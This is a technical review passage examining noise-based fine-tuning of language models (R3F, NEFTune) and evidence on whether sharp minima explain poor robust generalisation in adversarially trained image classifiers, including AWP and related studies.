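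Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced SMART's search with a single random draw. Their method, R3F, penalises the difference between the model's predictions with and without Gaussian or uniform noise on the embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives the best of ten runs for R3F and the published results for FreeLB and SMART. It covers paraphrase detection (QQP), grammatical acceptability (CoLA, scored by a correlation multiplied by 100) and sentiment (SST-2). Compute is measured in forward passes through the model, with a backward pass counted as two.

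| Fine-tuning | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 | 3 |
| Ordinary, improved settings | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 | 3 |
| FreeLB (adversarial) | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 | at least 6 |
| SMART (adversarial) | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 | at least 6 |
| R3F (random noise) | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 | 4 |

On these tasks, random noise did as well as an adversarial search with at most two thirds of the computation. The differences between the three perturbation methods are too small to rank them. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves on three tasks with ten random seeds, and R3F had a higher median and maximum on each task. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites this result as its reason for leaving FreeLB and SMART out of its tests, so it is not an independent check.

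The noise may account for little of R3F's benefit. Its scale is only 0.00001 per coordinate, and the penalty grows with the square of that. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained with dropout, which switched off a random 10% of units. If the two forward passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even without noise, and the penalty would come mostly from dropout. A run with the penalty but no noise would show how much the noise contributes.

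Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, used much larger noise and no penalty. They added uniform noise to the embeddings at every step of instruction fine-tuning and left the training answers unchanged. For a text of $L$ tokens with embeddings of dimension $d$, the noise in each coordinate is at most $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$ in magnitude, so the whole noise vector has a norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$ for any $L$. They took this scaling rule from FreeLB.

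The main measure is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, over 805 instructions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 trained on the Alpaca data set, noise raised this win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other data sets, it rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gains were smaller with a memory-saving form of fine-tuning and ChatGPT as the judge, where a 30-billion-parameter model went from 41.1% to at most 43.1%.

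Win rate does not measure clean accuracy, and the noise also made the answers longer, which people and automatic judges tend to prefer. Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the gains. The effects on their other measurements were much smaller. Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. For the model trained on Alpaca, the loss without noise was clearly higher on the training data and only slightly lower on a different instruction data set. The model also reproduced less of the exact wording of its training answers. One would expect these results from a regulariser that reduces overfitting to a small data set, and most of the jump in win rate may reflect a change in style. The comparisons are between noise and ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether adversarial perturbations of the same size would do better or worse.

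## Studies of whether sharpness explains poor robust generalisation

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new images. One explanation for this robust generalisation gap is that adversarial training leads to sharper minima, which generalise worse. Yamada and colleagues interpret their results this way. The explanation combines the curvature measurements with the older idea that flatter minima generalise better.

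Most measurements show that adversarial training raises sharpness, at least after the step size is cut. The link between sharpness and generalisation is less certain, even for ordinary training. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which sharpness often reflected the training settings more than how well the model generalised. In the MNIST experiments of Yamada and colleagues, the sharpest models did better on test images than on training images.

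A correlation between sharpness and the robust generalisation gap would not show that one causes the other, because how closely a network has fitted its training data could affect both. To show causation, an experiment has to change the sharpness while keeping the fit the same, or at least account for any difference in fit.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to *robust overfitting*. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

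Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) describe a typical run in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255, and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images and 43% of attacked test images, a gap of 41 points. They report that in ordinary training the gap on clean images is always below 10 points.

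Robust generalisation looks worse when measured by loss than by accuracy. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that the loss on attacked test images climbed to about 4, compared with 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. Most of this excess came from images that the network already misclassified, on which its wrong answers were very confident. The loss also rose on correctly classified images.

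The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Any other remedy therefore has to outperform the weights from the best epoch of plain adversarial training, not just those from the last.

### Sharper plots after the peak

Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along random, filter-normalised directions in weight space every 20 epochs. Up to the peak in test accuracy, the plots were flat and the robust generalisation gap was small. Afterwards, they became steeper as the gap grew. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under L2 attacks and with other step-size schedules.

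Wu and colleagues recomputed the attack each time they shifted the weights. Prabhu and colleagues had reused adversarial images built for the original weights, and Wu and colleagues blame this reuse for the earlier failure to connect sharpness with the robust generalisation gap. Images built for one network are usually weaker against another, so reusing them makes the loss look too low away from the original weights.

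Wu and colleagues also compared plain adversarial training run to the end with four alternatives: early stopping; TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images; MART, which puts more emphasis on misclassified images; and RST, which adds unlabelled images. All four had flatter plots and smaller gaps than plain training, and the methods with the flattest plots had the smallest gaps.

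Early stopping had the flattest plot and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy. It ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%, which left little room for a gap. A small gap can therefore mean that a network does well on new images, or just that it has not learned its training images well.

### Training against weight perturbations

To flatten the loss directly, Wu and colleagues perturb the weights as well as the inputs. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), solves

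$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\xi\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i\in S} L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i),$$

where $v_l$ is the shift applied to the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$. The bound $\xi$ is relative to the size of each layer, so layer rescaling doesn't change how strongly the method acts.

Each training step begins with ten PGD steps on the images. The trainer then moves the weights one step in the direction that most raises the batch's average loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Perturbing the weights adds about 8% to the training time. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best and last epochs, measured with 20-step PGD.

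| Data and attack | Plain, best | Plain, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| SVHN, L∞ | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.2% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 72.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks, AWP raises robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last epoch but only 2.6 at the best one. Most of its benefit therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. Under AutoAttack, AWP raised the accuracy of a wide residual network by 1.4 points with plain adversarial training, 3.1 with TRADES and 0.5 with RST. These gains are too consistent to dismiss, but they are small compared with a gap of 41 points.

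As $\xi$ rose from 0 to 0.02, the plots became steadily flatter and the gap steadily smaller. At 0.02, however, robust accuracy fell on both training and test images, so the flattest network in this series was again not the most robust.

Wu and colleagues also tried perturbing the weights randomly, which differs from AWP roughly as noise training differs from adversarial training. Random perturbations flattened the plot only when their norm was at least 60% of the weights' norm, and matched AWP at $\xi = 0.005$ only when the two norms were equal. At that size, the network had trouble fitting its training data, and robust test accuracy fell. Two networks with similarly flat plots thus differed in robust accuracy, so flatness in these plots cannot by itself determine it.

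They justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on the average test error of a network whose weights receive random noise. The bound adds three terms: the training error, the average rise in error caused by the noise, and a complexity term that shrinks with more data. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight, the complexity term is at least

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2 n}} .$$

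A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the noise is half as long as the weight vector, the term is more than 80. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not usefully limit it at this scale. The bound also concerns random weight shifts, which did not help in the experiments.

### Correlations across training methods

Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness numerically instead of relying on plots. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in robust test loss when each layer's weights are randomly shifted by up to 50% of their length. For their worst-case measure, they search for the weight shift and input shift that together do the most harm, with weight shifts limited to 0.075%. They call these measures of flatness, but this report calls them measures of sharpness because a higher value means a sharper loss. The table gives results for some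 of their CIFAR-10 networks, all adversarially trained at 8/255, with errors measured under AutoAttack.

| Addition to adversarial training | Training error | Test error | Test error, early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
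| Unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1% | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU activation | 5.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 1.71 | 4.20 |

Across all the models tested, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.54 for worst-case sharpness, which depends more on the chosen size of the weight shift. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. Rescaling the same network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness, as expected from Dinh and colleagues' argument.

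The figure of 0.85 is high, but both quantities come from the same loss on the same test images. A very confident network can have both a high loss where it is wrong and a large rise in loss when its weights change. Stutz and colleagues found that average-case sharpness on *training* images also predicts robust test loss. This avoids using the same images twice but does not rule out an effect of confidence.

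They prefer the loss to the error rate because, above a loss of about 2.3, reducing the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. For example, label smoothing, which trains towards slightly uncertain labels, nearly halved average-case sharpness but lowered the robust test error by only 1.6 points.

The training errors in the table suggest another interpretation. AWP reduced the gap between training and test error from 52.1 to 11.2 points. Of this 40.9-point reduction, 8.5 points came from lower test error and 32.4 from higher training error. Across the 19 methods in their main table, average-case sharpness has a correlation of 0.66 with test error and −0.86 with training error. Adjusting linearly for training error reduces the correlation with test error to about 0.05.

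In these networks, sharpness adds almost nothing to a prediction of test error once the training error is known. Sharpness may still matter, because flattening the loss may be what prevents overfitting, in which case adjusting for training error removes part of the real effect. Nineteen methods are also a small sample. But the data are equally consistent with the explanation that any strong regulariser limits how closely a network fits its training images, and that flatness is a by-product.

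Early stopping reduced the difference in test error between the best and worst methods to less than one point. Without it, the methods with the lowest test errors averaged 54.3% and those with the highest averaged 61.0%. With it, the averages were 53.6% and 54.4%. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find wide minima, had the lowest average-case sharpness of all 19 methods, yet with early stopping its test error was 2.3 points higher than that of plain adversarial training.

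### Curvature and the spread of the weights

Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, argue that curvature matters only in combination with how much the weights fluctuate. Mini-batch noise keeps the weights moving, so they treat the weights at step $t$ as a random cloud with covariance $\Sigma_t$. Their PAC-Bayes bound on the robust test loss, averaged over this cloud, includes the terms

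$$\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(H_t\Sigma_t)\;-\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\det\Sigma_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the weight Hessian of the adversarial loss and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the balance between terms. The trace term is the average rise in training loss caused by the fluctuations. The other term penalises a cloud that is too narrow, because such a cloud reflects a very specific choice of weights.

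Cutting the step size narrows the cloud, which lowers the trace term sharply and raises the other term only logarithmically. This matches the immediate jump in robust test accuracy. Over the next 50 epochs, the leading curvatures rose fourfold and the gradient noise along those directions doubled. The trace term grew again as robust test accuracy declined. Xu and Zhang conclude that this growth drives robust overfitting.

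Their own formula suggests that curvature may contribute less to the growth than gradient noise does. Take one direction with curvature $\lambda$, spread $\sigma^2$ and gradient-noise variance $c$, and let $\eta$ be the step size and $\kappa$ the momentum. Once the fluctuations settle,

$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,c}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)} .$$

The weights spread less along a steeper direction because it pulls them back more strongly. Far below the stability ceiling of $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, this smaller spread nearly cancels the effect of higher curvature on the product of the two. Raising the curvature from 1% to 4% of the ceiling increases the product by 3%, while raising it from 10% to 40% increases it by half. Doubling the gradient noise doubles the product in either case, and curvature dominates only near the ceiling.

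The evidence that the bound explains poor robust generalisation is that its estimated terms and the test error move together over time. The estimates cover the 20 leading directions out of millions and leave out the training loss and the error of the quadratic approximation. Xu and Zhang themselves present the estimates as a diagnosis, and cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues to support the view that no single measure reliably indicates robust generalisation.

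Under AWP, gradient noise and curvature both grew more slowly, but the training loss stayed high, and the terms that measure how far the average weights are from a local optimum gradually drifted. The paper suggests that AWP may penalise curvature too much and that a better method would spare the directions needed to fit robust features. Stutz and colleagues measured a high training error for AWP, which is consistent with an excessive penalty. The proposal to spare some directions relies on the claim that a low adversarial loss requires some sharp directions, and the paper's proof of this claim is incomplete.

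### When a weight shift equals an input shift

A different argument for flat minima treats perturbing the weights and perturbing the inputs as two forms of the same operation. For a linear score and a single example, this is exact. An L2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ cuts the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and the worst weight shift of length $\rho$ cuts it by $\rho\|x\|_2$. If the weight shift may be a fraction $\xi$ of the length of $w$, as in AWP, then $\rho = \xi\|w\|_2$ and

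$$\text{cut in margin} = \xi\,\|w\|_2\|x\|_2 ,$$

which is the effect of an input attack of size $\varepsilon = \xi\|x\|_2$. For an MNIST image of length 9, perturbing the weights by 1% is the same as attacking the image with $\varepsilon = 0.09$. The two training losses agree for every $w$, so they have the same minimisers.

The bound on the weight perturbation must be relative to the norm of the weights. With a fixed $\rho$, the perturbation reduces the margin by $\rho\|x\|_2$ regardless of the weights, so training can offset the reduction by increasing their norm. The reduction from an input attack grows with the norm of the weights, so larger weights don't offset it.

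The equivalence fails once there are several examples, because each input gets its own shift while all examples share one weight shift. If $n$ inputs have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, input attacks can cut every margin by the full amount, but the best shared weight shift cuts the average margin by only $1/\sqrt n$ of that amount, or a tenth for 100 examples. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction and use both perturbations because of it. They describe the input attack as a local worst case for each example and the weight perturbation as a global one.

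Depth breaks the symmetry in another way. Let a network compute features $\phi(x)$ and then the class scores $W\phi(x)$, where $W$ is its last weight matrix. If an input shift changes the features to $\phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ a size, the new scores are

$$W\big(\phi(x)+\Delta A\phi(x)\big) = (W + \Delta WA)\,\phi(x) .$$

Every input shift has the same effect on the scores as some shift in the last layer's weights. The converse does not hold, because a weight shift can have the same effect as a feature change that no small change to the image produces. Low sensitivity to weight shifts can therefore be sufficient, but is not necessary, for robustness near an input. The size of the weight shift needed to match a given input shift depends on how strongly the earlier layers amplify changes.

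### Flat regions and confident mistakes

Walter and colleagues use this identity to work out what flatness guarantees. For the last layer and one example, they define the *relative sharpness*

$$R = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|_2^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. This is the trace of the last layer's Hessian multiplied by the squared size of its weights. The sum is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain of its answer.

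Let $r$ be the smallest length of $\phi$ on the data, and suppose that $\phi$ never moves more than $\Lambda$ times as far as its input. For a network at a minimum, with inputs of length at most 1, they bound the rise in loss under an input shift of length $\delta$ by

$$\frac{\delta^2\Lambda^2}{2r^2}\,R \;+\; \frac{\delta^3\Lambda^6 km}{24r^3},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ the number of features. Lower sharpness reduces only the first term. When $R$ is zero, the loss is certain to rise by no more than $\tau$ only within the radius

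$$\frac{r}{\Lambda^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In this sense, as Walter and colleagues put it, flatness gives local but not global robustness.

The guarantee holds only within a finite radius, but a network does not necessarily fail beyond it. The bound also assumes that the gradient is zero on the example, which cross-entropy reaches only in the limit of complete certainty. On a confident example, the gradient and the curvature shrink together, so for a small enough shift the neglected first-order term is larger than the second-order term.

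The formula for $R$ leads to a simpler objection to flatness. Multiplying $W$ by a positive constant scales every class score equally, so the predicted classes do not change. In a logistic regression example with margin 2, $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2 = 4$ and probability $q$ of the wrong class, $\|w\|_2^2\|x\|_2^2\,q(1-q)$ is 1.68. Multiplying the weights by 10 lowers it to about 0.000003, but the distance from the input to the decision boundary does not change. Unlike the layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues, this scaling changes the predicted probabilities, so it still affects measures that allow for layer rescaling.

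Walter and colleagues applied this scaling to trained image classifiers, with factors from 0.25 to 50, and measured the loss along attack paths of up to 25 small L2 steps. With larger factors, the loss stayed flat over more of the path, and with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant before rising abruptly. The scaling cannot change which points on the path the network classifies correctly, so the loss around an image can be very flat while the network remains as vulnerable as before.

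They also measured relative sharpness during an L∞ attack at 8/255. It rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. They call this flat region of confident mistakes the "uncanny valley". This follows from the formula because $q(1-q)$ is the same at equal distances on either side of the boundary. It equals 0.018 at margins of both 4 and −4, while the loss is 0.018 at 4 and 4.018 at −4.

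These experiments study attacks on individual images in networks with ordinary training, so they don't directly test what causes the gap after adversarial training. But they show that a common measure of sharpness depends on both how much the features change under an attack and how confident the last layer is, so correlations between sharpness and robust loss may reflect either.

### Which experiments changed sharpness

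All four studies contain some intervention, but in each one the sharpness changed together with something else that could explain the result.

| Study | What changed the sharpness | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weight perturbations of different sizes | Fit to the training data |
| Stutz and colleagues | Different regularisers, optimisers, activations and data | Fit to the training data, confidence |
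| Xu and Zhang | Cuts in the step size, AWP | Gradient noise, fit to the training data |
| Walter and colleagues | Scaling the last layer after training | Confidence only |

The plots before and after the accuracy peak, the correlations across methods and the changes in sharpness along an attack path are observational evidence. AWP provides the best evidence for a causal effect, because researchers can vary its strength while keeping the data, network and attack the same. It also improves on the best epoch of plain training, so its benefit is hard to explain as a form of early stopping. A stricter test would compare networks with equal robust training loss but different sharpness.

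The main experiments in these papers do not include networks trained on random input noise, which would help to separate the effect of the adversary from the difficulty of fitting perturbed images. The networks that Ford and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a gap of about 37 points between noisy training and test images, close to the 41 points that Wu and colleagues measured under attack, though the perturbations and networks differ. A large gap on perturbed images can therefore arise without an adversary. Ford and colleagues did not report the sharpness of their networks, so we cannot tell from their results whether this gap also occurs with sharp minima.
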